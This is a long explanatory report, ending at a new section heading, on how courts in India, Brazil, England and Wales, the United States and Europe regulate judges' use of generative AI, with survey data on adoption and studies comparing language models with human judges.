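# Court rules on the use of AI in judging: what they permit, require and enforce

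## Who makes the rules, whom they bind and how courts use AI

Adjudication is deciding a legal dispute by applying the law to the facts. A judge hears the parties, decides which evidence to believe, works out what the law requires and announces a result that the state will enforce, such as a payment, an eviction or a prison sentence. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, judges and their staff have had AI available for nearly every step, from transcribing a hearing to drafting the judgment. Most of the rules on how they may use it date from 2023 or later.

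The rules deal mainly with generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or code in response to an instruction. They address judicial officers (judges, magistrates and tribunal members with authority to decide cases) and court staff, such as law clerks who write research memos and registry staff who list hearings. Separate rules often cover court users, meaning the lawyers, litigants, witnesses and experts who appear before a court or file documents with it.

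Courts also do administrative work. In the draft regulations attached to the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), the court's AI committee defines an adjudicatory function as one that directly applies law to facts to determine a party's rights, liabilities, status or obligations. It classes filing, scheduling, issuing summonses, computing fees and copying documents as administrative. It classes the recording of evidence as adjudicatory, although taking down a witness's testimony may seem clerical. The High Court in the Indian state of Kerala has already made an AI tool compulsory for taking down testimony in courts across the state, according to the Hindi-language news outlet Jagran (2026).

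### What courts use AI for

Much of the AI use that courts describe publicly is clerical. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that pilots in England and Wales cover summarising, transcription, redaction, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, analysing documents and administrative work. UNESCO (2024) gives other examples in a consultation draft of its guidelines for courts. Brazil's Supreme Court has a system, VICTOR, that processes thousands of appeals and helps find those that meet an entry requirement known as "general repercussion". India's Supreme Court has SUVAS, which translates documents between English and Indian languages. Judges in Argentina have used large language models to summarise their own decisions in plain language.

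The best figures on individual judges come from the United States. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey by Daniel Linna, V.S. Subrahmanian and three co-authors, who drew a stratified random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents said they use at least one AI tool in their judicial work.

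That count is generous. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 5.4% of the judges use a tool daily, 17% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely, which adds up to 61.6%. But when asked about tasks, 50.9% said they do not use AI in their work, although only 38.4% had said they never use any of the listed tools. Roughly one judge in eight therefore seems to have answered as a user on one question and a non-user on the other. One respondent asked whether text prediction counted.

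Legal research is the most common use of AI, at 30%, although the English judiciary advises its judges against using AI for it. Reviewing documents follows at 15.5%, then summarising at 7.3% and preparing timelines at 5.5%. Only 1.8%, or two judges, use AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, and the same share said that they use it to "make decisions". Another 4.5% use it to inform decisions. The judges reported using AI for legal research less often themselves than they reported it for others in their chambers (39.8%), and several said they were not sure how their staff use it.

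As for products, 38.4% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. Bankruptcy judges were the heaviest users, with 32.2% using an AI tool daily or weekly, compared with 13.9% of district judges, who run the federal trial courts.

The margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, so even at the low end, a majority of judges have at least tried an AI tool. But that margin covers only random sampling error. Nearly four in five of the sampled judges did not answer, and the researchers warn that judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. They also warn that some judges may have adjusted their answers to fit what they think others approve of. Only six appeals judges took part, too few to draw any conclusions about the federal appeals courts.

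The available European survey uses a different unit, as each respondent answered for a court system. In October 2025 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, approached members of its network on court technology in 43 member states and heard from 33. In CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), 46% of those respondents confirm that their courts use generative AI. Of that group, 74% named off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or DeepL and 52% named custom-built ones; some had both. The uses reported most often were summarising documents and other editorial help. No respondent reported using generative AI to quantify the likely outcome of a case. Because a "yes" could mean anything from one trial project to licences for all staff, comparing the 46% with the American 60%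 does not show that Europe is behind.

UNESCO's 2023 survey is out of date, but its findings explain why so many rules followed. It found that 93% of "judicial operators" were familiar with AI, 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT for work, and 9% worked in an organisation that had issued guidelines or offered training. UNESCO counts prosecutors and lawyers as judicial operators, so the 44% does not describe judges alone.

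Law firms probably use AI more than courts do, but the surveys differ too widely to say how much more. CEPEJ cites a 2024 poll of 712 legal professionals by the publisher Wolters Kluwer in which 68% of law firms used generative AI at least weekly. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules, cites another survey in which only 26% of legal professionals used it in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier.

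### Hallucination, and why an error in court is different

A hallucination is AI output that looks plausible but is false or unsupported. Lawyers became familiar with the word through invented precedents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023, an American court punished lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. Williams reports that one public database now lists more than 2,293 incidents of this kind. A judge in the federal survey said that a law clerk finished a memo, gave the same question to an AI tool out of curiosity, and found that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

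Some definitions of hallucination are broader than others. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, defines hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results", a description that fits almost any mistake. CEPEJ uses a narrower and more useful test, which is whether the input or reference knowledge faithfully supports the output. It distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds something impossible or false. This matters for summaries, because a model can turn "the witness did not see the car" into "the witness saw the car", and checking the citations would not reveal the error. India's drafters cover this kind of error by expressly including the misstatement of evidence in their definition.

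The error rate depends heavily on the product and the task. Williams cites one study in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of case-law questions incorrectly, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Each study tested particular products at one time, as Williams points out, so neither gives the error rate of the tools judges have now.

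A fake case is worse in a judgment than in a lawyer's brief, mostly because of who reads it next. A brief goes to an opponent, who has every reason to check the citations, and then to a judge. But a judgment takes effect, and the party it harms has to notice the error, pay for an appeal and perhaps wait for months. If the ruling was about bail or a sentence, the party may spend that time in custody.

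A false statement of law in a judgment can also affect people who had nothing to do with the original dispute. In common-law countries, the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, and even a non-binding ruling can persuade a judge in a later case. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which an Indian trial court relied on precedents that AI had fabricated and the matter went up to the country's Supreme Court. One of the American judges wrote in the survey that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations.

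Judges owe the parties reasons, and CEPEJ lists adequate reasoning among the guarantees of a fair trial. The losing party reads the reasons to decide whether to appeal, and the appeal court reads them to see whether the judge went wrong. The reasons serve these purposes only if they are the ones that led the judge to the decision. If a model writes a fluent justification for a result that the judge reached by instinct, or that the model itself suggested, the text misleads readers about how the decision was made, even if every citation is genuine. Law firms do not have this problem because nobody expects a brief to record how the lawyer came to believe the argument.

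Using AI in court can also affect judicial independence, the principle that judges decide free of pressure from government, the parties or anyone else. An AI supplier chooses its model's training data and settings and can change them between hearings. Often a government ministry buys or manages the software. A law firm can treat these arrangements as ordinary procurement, but a court has to ask whether they give somebody outside it influence over its decisions, perhaps unintentionally.

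To protect confidentiality, nearly all the rules distinguish between public AI systems and approved tools. A public AI system is a service outside the court's control, such as a consumer chatbot, whose provider or other users may see or reuse what a judge types in. The English judiciary tells judges to regard anything they enter into a public chatbot as published to all the world. An approved tool is an AI product that a court authority has cleared for official work. Both may run on the same model, but their contracts and set-up differ. CEPEJ notes that various countries now let courts use generative AI under confidentiality agreements and guarantees that the supplier will not retrain its models on the courts' data.

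### Who writes the rules

Judges make most of the rules on AI in judging because the judiciary is independent. In December 2025, a member of the UK Parliament asked what safeguards applied to AI in the courts of England and Wales. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). The judges' latest text, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, came from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI.

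India's judiciary divides responsibility for its AI rules among many courts. A Supreme Court committee wrote the draft regulations, but the Chief Justice of India must issue a notification before they take effect in the Supreme Court, and each High Court's Chief Justice must do the same for that court and the courts and tribunals below it. The High Courts may choose different dates for different provisions. India has 25 High Courts, each with administrative autonomy (Singla, 2026, *Governing AI In Indian Courts*). Even after the text is final, whether the rules apply could for some time depend on the state.

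In the American federal courts, a single judge may make the rules. In the survey, judges reported what they allow in their own chambers: 7.4% permit and encourage AI, 25.9% permit it, 17.6% discourage it without formally banning it, 20.4% formally prohibit it and 24.1% have no official policy. A law clerk who changes jobs within one courthouse could go from being encouraged to use AI to being forbidden to use it. The labels are also imprecise: one judge who "prohibits" AI lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw, and one who "permits" it doesn't let it generate the content of any order or opinion.

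State courts are more centralised. New York has one policy for its whole court system. An advisory committee of judges, administrators, practising lawyers and academics drafted it alongside their regular jobs. California's Judicial Council adopted a statewide rule that leaves the detailed policy to each court.

Legislators play a marginal role. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if they help judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply law to facts. This classification brings duties of risk management and human oversight. CEPEJ and UNESCO write guidance, which, unlike a binding rule, creates no legal duty and has no legal sanction of its own.

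The table gives the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Addressees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for Judicial Office Holders (England and Wales) | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | December 2023; new versions April and October 2025 | Judicial officers, clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff | October 2025 version is current |
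| Position Statement (England and Wales) | Sir Colin Birss, for the judiciary | 9 October 2026 | Senior judges, working with the Judicial Office, the courts service and the Ministry of Justice | Current, alongside the guidance |
| Resolution 615/2025 (Brazil) | National Council of Justice | 2025 | Brazil's courts | In force |
| Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026 (India) | AI Committee of the Supreme Court | 3 June 2026 | All courts, and tribunals and statutory commissions that adjudicate; partly court users | Draft; comments closed 15 July 2026 |
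| Rule 10.430 (California) | Judicial Council of California | 2025 | State courts: their staff, and judicial officers for work outside deciding cases | In force |
| Interim AI policy (New York) | Unified Court System | 10 October 2025 | All judges and nonjudicial employees | In force, subject to revision |
| Part 161 (New York) | Unified Court System | March 2026 | Lawyers and parties, including those without a lawyer | In effect since 1 June 2026 |
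| Guidelines on generative AI for courts | CEPEJ | 4–5 December 2025 | Authorities that administer justice, and judicial professionals | Current |
| Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals | UNESCO | December 2025 | Judicial organisations, and individual judges and staff | Current; follow the 2024 draft |

India's text was still a draft when Jagran reported on it on 24 November 2026, more than four months after the consultation closed. If it takes effect, it will be India's first comprehensive national framework with binding force, according to Live Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*. The committee first allowed little more than two weeks for comments, then extended the deadline after requests for more time.

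In England, the position statement of October 2026 supplements the guidance without replacing it, and Birss describes the two as complementary and not overlapping. Scottish Legal News' *England* dates the versions of the guidance to December 2023, April 2025 and October 2025. The latest version is itself dated 8 October, but UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) gives 31 October. That version made modest changes. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), mentions a longer glossary, more on bias and hallucinations, and directions for reporting an accidental disclosure of private information.

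UNESCO's 2024 draft guidelines were due to launch in November of that year, but the final version appeared thirteen months later. The draft lists the official texts that existed at the time, from Australia, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Brazil's dated from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

The column of addressees does not separate rules for the organisations that choose and buy AI systems from rules for the individuals who use them. UNESCO's draft has a part for each. England divides them between two documents. The guidance covers how judges should use AI, and the position statement covers how the senior judiciary should test, adopt and supervise tools. The division matters because a judge can follow the guidance fully and still have a badly chosen tool.

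### Rules for judges and rules for court users

Public argument about AI in court is mostly about lawyers who file fake citations, and the resulting rules bind court users rather than judges. New York has separate rules for the two groups. Its interim policy covers judges and court employees on any device they use for court work, including their own (Getman 2025, *New York State Courts Announce Interim Policy for AI Use*). Part 161 covers lawyers and parties, and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt for the filings they receive. Singapore's guide for court users makes the party who submits a document fully responsible for the accuracy of any AI-generated content in it, according to Live Law.

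Even the section on court users in the English guidance is written for judges. It lists signs that a chatbot may have written a filing, such as unfamiliar citations, American spelling or a chatbot's refusal left in the text, and suggests what a judge might ask a litigant who has no lawyer. The Civil Justice Council separately recommended new duties for court users in England in October 2026. Witnesses and experts would have to declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, as Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

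India's committee has covered both groups in one draft. Lawyers may prepare pleadings and evidence with AI but must tell the court when they do, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*. One version of this duty is awkwardly placed in the definition of generative AI. After explaining the term, the definition bans filing AI-generated content without disclosure and verification, so a litigant who skipped the definitions would miss the ban.

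A judge can reject a lawyer's filing, order the lawyer to pay costs or report the lawyer to a professional regulator. Nobody in the courtroom has comparable power over the judge, and judicial independence limits what anyone outside it may do. So a strict rule for lawyers is not evidence that the judge who applies it is bound by one too. In England, an expert may soon have to declare that they used AI to help with a report, while the judge who reads that report has no general duty to describe the research or preparation behind the judgment.

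## Which tasks AI may do, and which are forbidden

Most rules for judges begin by sorting tasks. India's committee wrote separate lists of permitted and forbidden tasks. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) sorted tasks by risk. The English judiciary and CEPEJ instead gave advice on what AI is good and bad for.

### Lists, risk classes and advice

Regulation 19 of the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) permits courts to use AI for tasks including transcription, translation, legal research, summarising documents, anonymising judgments and running chatbots that explain procedure to litigants. Even for these tasks, a court needs prior written approval from the Supreme Court's new AI body or the High Court's AI committee, and nominated officers must supervise the tool and verify its output. The list is "illustrative and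 not exhaustive", and the same authorities can approve other tasks.

Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions that no authority may relax, including bans on decisions by AI alone, risk scoring and the continuous monitoring of judges and lawyers. Regulation 16, however, sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. Anyone who refuses or restricts an AI tool must record the reasons in writing, so refusing a tool takes about as much paperwork as approving a new one.

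CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sorts AI systems into three tiers. Article 10 bans a few types of system because their risk is excessive. An annex lists five high-risk and eight low-risk purposes. A court may use high-risk tools, but it must assess their effect on fundamental rights, publish the conclusions, and audit and monitor each tool for as long as it runs. Judges and staff may not use private or external language models for high-risk purposes. Low-risk tools need registration and periodic review. A national committee reviews the high-risk list at least once a year and can reclassify individual tools.

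The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarising, preparing presentations and administrative work as "potentially useful tasks" for judges in England and Wales, and legal research and legal analysis as "tasks not recommended". It has no list of forbidden tasks. CEPEJ sorts uses into suitable and unsuitable ones in more detail. It recommends that courts introduce AI for administrative support first and for draft decisions last, in standardised disputes such as small debts where all the evidence is on paper.

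The methods differ most for uses the drafters did not foresee. Suppose a supplier offers a tool that compares a judge's proposed sentence with 500 earlier ones. An Indian court would need written approval to use it. A Brazilian court would classify the tool, probably as low-risk, because the annex puts tools that detect departures from past patterns of decision in that class. An English judge would find no guidance on such tools and would have to rely on general advice about accuracy and personal responsibility.

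Some of these limits will also become outdated sooner than others. The English judiciary's stated objection to using AI for legal analysis is that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That was an assessment of the products of October 2025, and each new generation of models weakens it. A judge with a better, approved tool could even argue that the objection never applied to it. CEPEJ has a similar argument against giving AI novel questions of interpretation, but adds one about constitutional review that does not depend on how capable AI is. Its drafters would reserve that work for humans even if AI became capable of it, because it affects how citizens have decided to govern themselves.

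### Where the lines fall

| Task | India (draft) | Brazil | England and Wales | CEPEJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | Permitted with approval | Low risk, with human supervision | Potentially useful | Suitable, if a judge verifies the summary |
| Translation | Permitted with approval and a human check | Not classified | No advice | Not among the listed uses |
| Legal research | Permitted with approval | Finding precedents is low risk | Not recommended | Suitable for suggesting case law |
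| Drafting reasons | Not listed; needs specific approval | Low risk if the judge instructs and finalises | No separate advice | Drafts in standardised cases; reasoning stays with the judge |
| Weighing evidence | No general ban; scoring credibility forbidden | High risk | AI cannot replace the judge's own engagement | Not for delegation |
| Sentencing | Advisory output only, with a human in the loop | Not named; applying law to facts is high risk | No advice | Full human intervention where liberty is at stake |
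| Predicting a case's outcome | Forbidden | Not named; analysing past decisions is low risk | No advice | No express advice |
| Risk scoring | Forbidden for any court purpose | Predicting crime is forbidden in the reasoning of decisions | No advice | Cites the EU's ban on predicting offences |

All four permit summarising, even though choosing what to include and where to put it involves some weighing of the evidence. For example, a model might put three statements for the prosecution on the first page and the alibi on the ninth. The Brazilian annex makes this easy to miss because it classes weighing testimony as high-risk, but condensing it for the judge who will weigh it as low-risk. In England, "judges must always read the underlying documents". If judges do this, it removes most of the problem, but it also takes up much of the time that the summary saved.

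India's committee requires a human to check each translation for accuracy and "fidelity to the original". The judge often cannot do this because they don't read the original language.

Court rules disagree on using AI for legal research. Under the English guidance, AI is a poor way to find information that a judge cannot verify, though it may remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. New Zealand's courts list research among the uses that need extra care, according to *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, a comparative table by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission. India and Brazil accept research as a normal use. The rules differ partly because they concern different products. The English warning is about chatbots that do not answer from an authoritative legal database, and a tool that searches one has a different failure rate.

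The best evidence on how judges divide their work with such a tool comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another received the same tool but only a general course on law and technology. The control group took the general course without access to the tool.

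Judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing. The targeted training quadrupled use compared with the general course. It also led judges to make fewer open-ended legal queries, which are harder to verify, and to ask the tool more often to improve or summarise existing text. At the median level of exposure to the tool and the targeted training, a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Appeals fell slightly.

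This supports sorting tasks by how easily a judge can check the result, roughly as the English guidance does. It also suggests that training can move judges towards safer tasks without a ban. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on use. Appeal rates capture only the mistakes a losing party noticed and could afford to contest. The researchers also estimated the gain in resolved cases by comparing districts rather than individual judges.

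Courts differ widely on whether AI may draft a judge's reasons. In Brazil a judge may decide a case, tell a model the result and the grounds, and have it write the supporting text, as long as the judge supervises and settles the final version. The Supreme Court of South Carolina forbids AI drafting of orders and opinions "without direct human oversight and approval", so it allows drafting that has both. The High Court of Kerala is stricter and prohibits AI for decision-making or legal reasoning, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The Supreme Court of New South Wales also bars judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment or to analyse evidence in preparation for them, under guidelines in effect since February 2025.

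The disagreement is about whether writing is part of deciding. Judges sometimes find, halfway through a judgment, that the reasons do not support the result they intended. A fluent AI draft removes that test, because a model can usually produce arguments for either side. In a routine debt claim with no defence, a judge has little to discover by writing, so the Brazilian approach does less harm. India's drafters left the question open. Regulation 19 does not mention drafting judgments, but another provision directs a new committee of judges and staff to develop tools "to assist in adjudication".

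Few court rules flatly prohibit using AI to weigh evidence or decide sentences. Brazil's annex classes as high-risk the tasks of assessing evidence, classifying facts as crimes and reaching conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts, so a court may use its own AI for them if it does the assessments and audits. India bans AI sentencing only where there is no human in the loop. Where there is one, a model may propose a sentence, which the judge must treat as advisory. CEPEJ is stricter, at least in principle. Its drafters accept language models for collecting evidence during an investigation but not for assessing evidence at trial.

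India forbids "dispute-outcome prediction", but the ban is in a proviso to the presumption favouring AI, not among the absolute prohibitions of regulation 20. Brazil classes statistical analysis of past decisions as low-risk if it does not replace human evaluation or pass moral judgment on evidence or people. CEPEJ favours detecting similar claims that a court can resolve in the same way. The practical difference between these positions is small, because a judge can infer the likely outcome of a claim from a tool that only reports that the court allowed 92% of similar ones.

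### Risk scoring

India's ban is the broadest. No court may use AI to give a person a numerical or categorical score for future conduct "for any purpose in Court processes". The drafters give flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility and credibility as examples. A separate clause forbids using AI to predict the behaviour of parties, witnesses or lawyers. Read literally, the two clauses would stop a court from using AI to work out which defendants need a text reminder of a hearing.

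Brazil's ban is narrower in purpose. CNJ forbids tools that assess personality traits, characteristics or behaviour to predict crimes or reoffending, if the tools are used in the reasoning of judicial decisions ("na fundamentação de decisões judiciais"). It also forbids ranking people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. The reminder tool would probably be allowed in Brazil as a high-risk system for profiling behaviour, because its output is never used in the reasoning of a decision.

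Some American courts, by contrast, began allowing judges to use risk scores years ago. New Jersey has used the Public Safety Assessment statewide since 2017 to help judges decide on pretrial release. It adds up points for nine factors, such as age, pending charges and earlier missed court dates, and produces separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS, provided that it did not determine the sentence.

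India's ban might not cover the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed table of points that a clerk can add up on paper. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, learns, and generates" outputs from data. If the assessment falls outside that definition, an Indian court could use a crude score but not a sophisticated one, even if the sophisticated one were more accurate.

The argument for banning risk scores in bail decisions is that they carry past patterns of policing and prosecution into the next decision and rate a person by what similar people did. A defendant who could dispute a missed hearing in 2022 has little way to challenge a rating of five out of six. The argument against a ban is that bail law requires judges to predict whether the defendant will come back, with or without a score, and nobody publishes error rates for judges' own predictions. A ban is defensible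 if defendants can contest a judge's prediction more easily than a machine's. But although it removes the tool's errors, it doesn't ensure that courts will wrongly detain fewer people.

### What "alone" and "solely" do

India's central prohibition covers judicial outcomes reached "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone or solely on the basis of" AI output. Suppose a judge opens an AI draft dismissing a claim, looks at it for forty seconds, changes a heading and signs. The judge could have rejected the draft, so on an ordinary reading the choice to issue it is a human contribution and AI did not decide "alone". The judge may well have complied with the ban without doing any of the work of judging.

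Similar wording appears in many places. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes South Korean guidelines under which judges should not rely "exclusively on AI" to find facts and to interpret and apply the law. Delaware's courts and the Canadian Judicial Council tell judges not to delegate their decisions, but a judge who signs an AI draft has not formally delegated the decision. China's Supreme People's Court wrote in 2022 that AI may not decide in place of a judge and that its results are only for reference, but a judge who signs an AI draft can call it a reference. Even the EU's ban on predicting criminal offences, which CEPEJ offers as an example to countries outside the EU, covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits.

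Drafters keep choosing words like "alone" because without them a ban could cover uses that the rules permit. India's definition of algorithmic decision-making includes using an algorithm's output to "inform" a decision, so without "alone", regulation 20 would forbid the legal research that regulation 19 permits. Few people would want to forbid all influence. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which covers an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, describes a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this and found the answer helpful, but the point did not decide the case.

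Kerala's total ban on AI in decision-making and reasoning applies to the forty-second judge, but also to a careful judge who has already written a decision and wants a tool to check it for flaws.

Other rules state what the judge must do. India requires "independent judicial evaluation" of any AI output on an adjudicative question. In Brazil, a judge who uses a language model must guide, interpret, verify and review its work, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ) also bans tools whose output the judge cannot change. Hong Kong's judges should decide independently and personally. These duties prohibit a judge from signing an AI draft after forty seconds, which a ban on decisions made "solely" by AI does not, but their effect depends on what counts as a real review and whether anyone could tell that one took place.

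### One bail file under four sets of rules

A man charged with burglary applies for bail. His 180-page file includes a police report, his criminal record, two missed court dates and a letter from his employer. An AI tool condenses it to two pages. The summary ends with a warning that he is at high risk of missing his trial and a suggestion that the court refuse bail. The judge reads the summary, spends five minutes on the file and refuses bail in her own words.

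In India, the summary is lawful if the court has approval for the tool, but the risk rating at the end is unlawful. Rating the man's likelihood of missing court as "high" gives him a categorical score, and the ban on risk scoring names flight risk and bail eligibility. The ban covers producing the score as well as relying on it, so it applies however carefully the judge considered the rating. If the supplier deleted the rating and left only the suggestion to refuse bail, the answer would be less clear. AI is allowed to give advisory output on an adjudicative question, but a suggestion to refuse bail because the man may flee still implies a prediction about his conduct, which another clause forbids. A cautious court would switch the suggestion off.

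A Brazilian court would class summarising as low-risk. But suggesting that the court refuse bail is high-risk, because it is a conclusion about how the law applies to particular facts, and even a short suggestion at the end changes the duties for the whole tool. The court then needs an impact assessment and regular audits, and it may not use a private or external language model for the task. The flight-risk rating seems to fall outside the ban on crime prediction, because missing a trial is different from committing another burglary. The ban would have applied if the tool had predicted a burglary and the judge had used that prediction in her reasons.

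The English guidance contains nothing specific on bail, risk scores or suggested outcomes. Under the guidance, the summary is potentially useful, but the suggested outcome is legal analysis, which is not recommended. The judge's clear failure is that she did not read the underlying documents. If she had read all 180 pages, she would have met the guidance's firmest requirement, even if she had seen the suggested outcome first.

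The CEPEJ guidelines require "full human judicial intervention" in cases that may deprive somebody of liberty, and they confine generative AI to "technical support functions". That probably allows a neutral summary but not a suggested result. Yet the guidelines also call for human-readable explanations of "AI-generated recommendations affecting liberty", which would be pointless if judges never received such recommendations. The stricter reading, that AI may not suggest results in these cases, makes more sense because the guidelines recommend pilots in small debts and standard fines, not in matters like bail.

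In India and Brazil, whether a use of AI is permitted depends mostly on what the tool displayed, so a supplier could fix a problem by changing a setting. In England it depends on what the judge read, which no setting controls.

### Should courts keep AI from deciding cases?

The usual justification for the ban is legitimacy. CEPEJ reserves judicial power to judges under national constitutions and laws, and wants every litigant to have meaningful access to a human judge. On this view, a judge has authority because the state appointed that person through a known procedure and can remove them through another. A model that was right more often than a judge would still lack that authority unless legislators or a constitution granted it some.

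The duty to give reasons is another argument. Posner said in his lecture that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a related test, in which models predicted the results of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and human annotators scored their reasoning. Across 60 scored answers, the correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the prediction matched the court's result was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Thorough reasoning was therefore no sign of a correct prediction. The sample is small, though, and agreeing with the court is not quite the same as being legally correct.

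The argument from reasons also counts against human judges. Posner describes a "paradox of the official story", the gap between how judges justify decisions in public and how they reach them. If the reasons human judges give are also partly for show, machine reasons are not uniquely suspect, and the case for the ban depends more on the argument from authority.

The main contrary evidence comes from experiments that gave models the same cases as judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that other researchers had tested on 31 US federal judges. The case, an appeal in a war crimes prosecution, had four versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges much more than precedent did. GPT-4o, like law students in the original experiment, was influenced much more by precedent.

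Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They describe this in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case in which a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in a car accident, and the court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the study compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges and varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 was right every time, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

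An answer counted as "right" if it followed the law as the experimenters understood it, so the results don't establish that the AI judged better than the humans. Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using discretion that the law allows. They also suggest that experienced judges depart from rules for good reasons. That is possible, but the war crimes experiment doesn't show it. The defendant's personal appeal had no obvious bearing on the legal question, and many people would call its influence bias. The experiment also had only 31 judges spread over four versions, about eight for each, which is too few to settle much about judges in general.

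*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a much larger test, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced the rule against fairness in the particular case, while the models followed whichever they had been told to follow and largely ignored the other. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Prompts about sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, unlike in the failed attempts with GPT-4o, but they remained far more rigid than people. This is a more serious objection to AI judges than hallucination, because much of the law requires judges to strike that balance. All the models in these comparisons are now well behind the best available, so it is unclear whether current models are as rigid.

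In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. The strongest model the examiners singled out was GPT-4.1, which is several generations behind today's models, so that figure is not good evidence against current systems. It is harder to dismiss the examiners' observation that the best answers looked professionally drafted to non-experts even when they got the law wrong.

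One objection to all such tests is that legal questions often have no agreed right answer to score against. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoided this problem for contracts. They hid a negotiated term in real agreements and asked people and language models to predict it. Laypeople succeeded about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Where the parties had made an unusual choice, the models' success rate fell to around 60%, still ahead of every human group. This is strong evidence that models can recover what parties meant, but it does not cover disputes where the parties never agreed, or where a court must decide whether to enforce what they wrote. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts weigh the predictions as evidence that either side can contest.

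Consistency is the other attraction. Katz and Zamir found that models vary much less than people, but this holds only within a single model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 advised breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. The systems were advising a party, not ruling on a case, but if a court let a model decide, the court's choice of supplier would settle a disputed question of legal philosophy, probably without anyone noticing. The difference between models supports Pruss and Allen, who in *Against AI Jurisprudence* reject the hope that language models will make judging more objective.

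The evidence therefore supports letting models test a judge's reading of a contract or a rule, but gives little support for letting them decide cases. The question is harder in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform. If parties knowingly choose an AI arbitrator, most of the objection about its authority no longer applies. It still applies to consumers who clicked through standard terms, because they have not really made that choice.

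## Approved tools and the protection of case information

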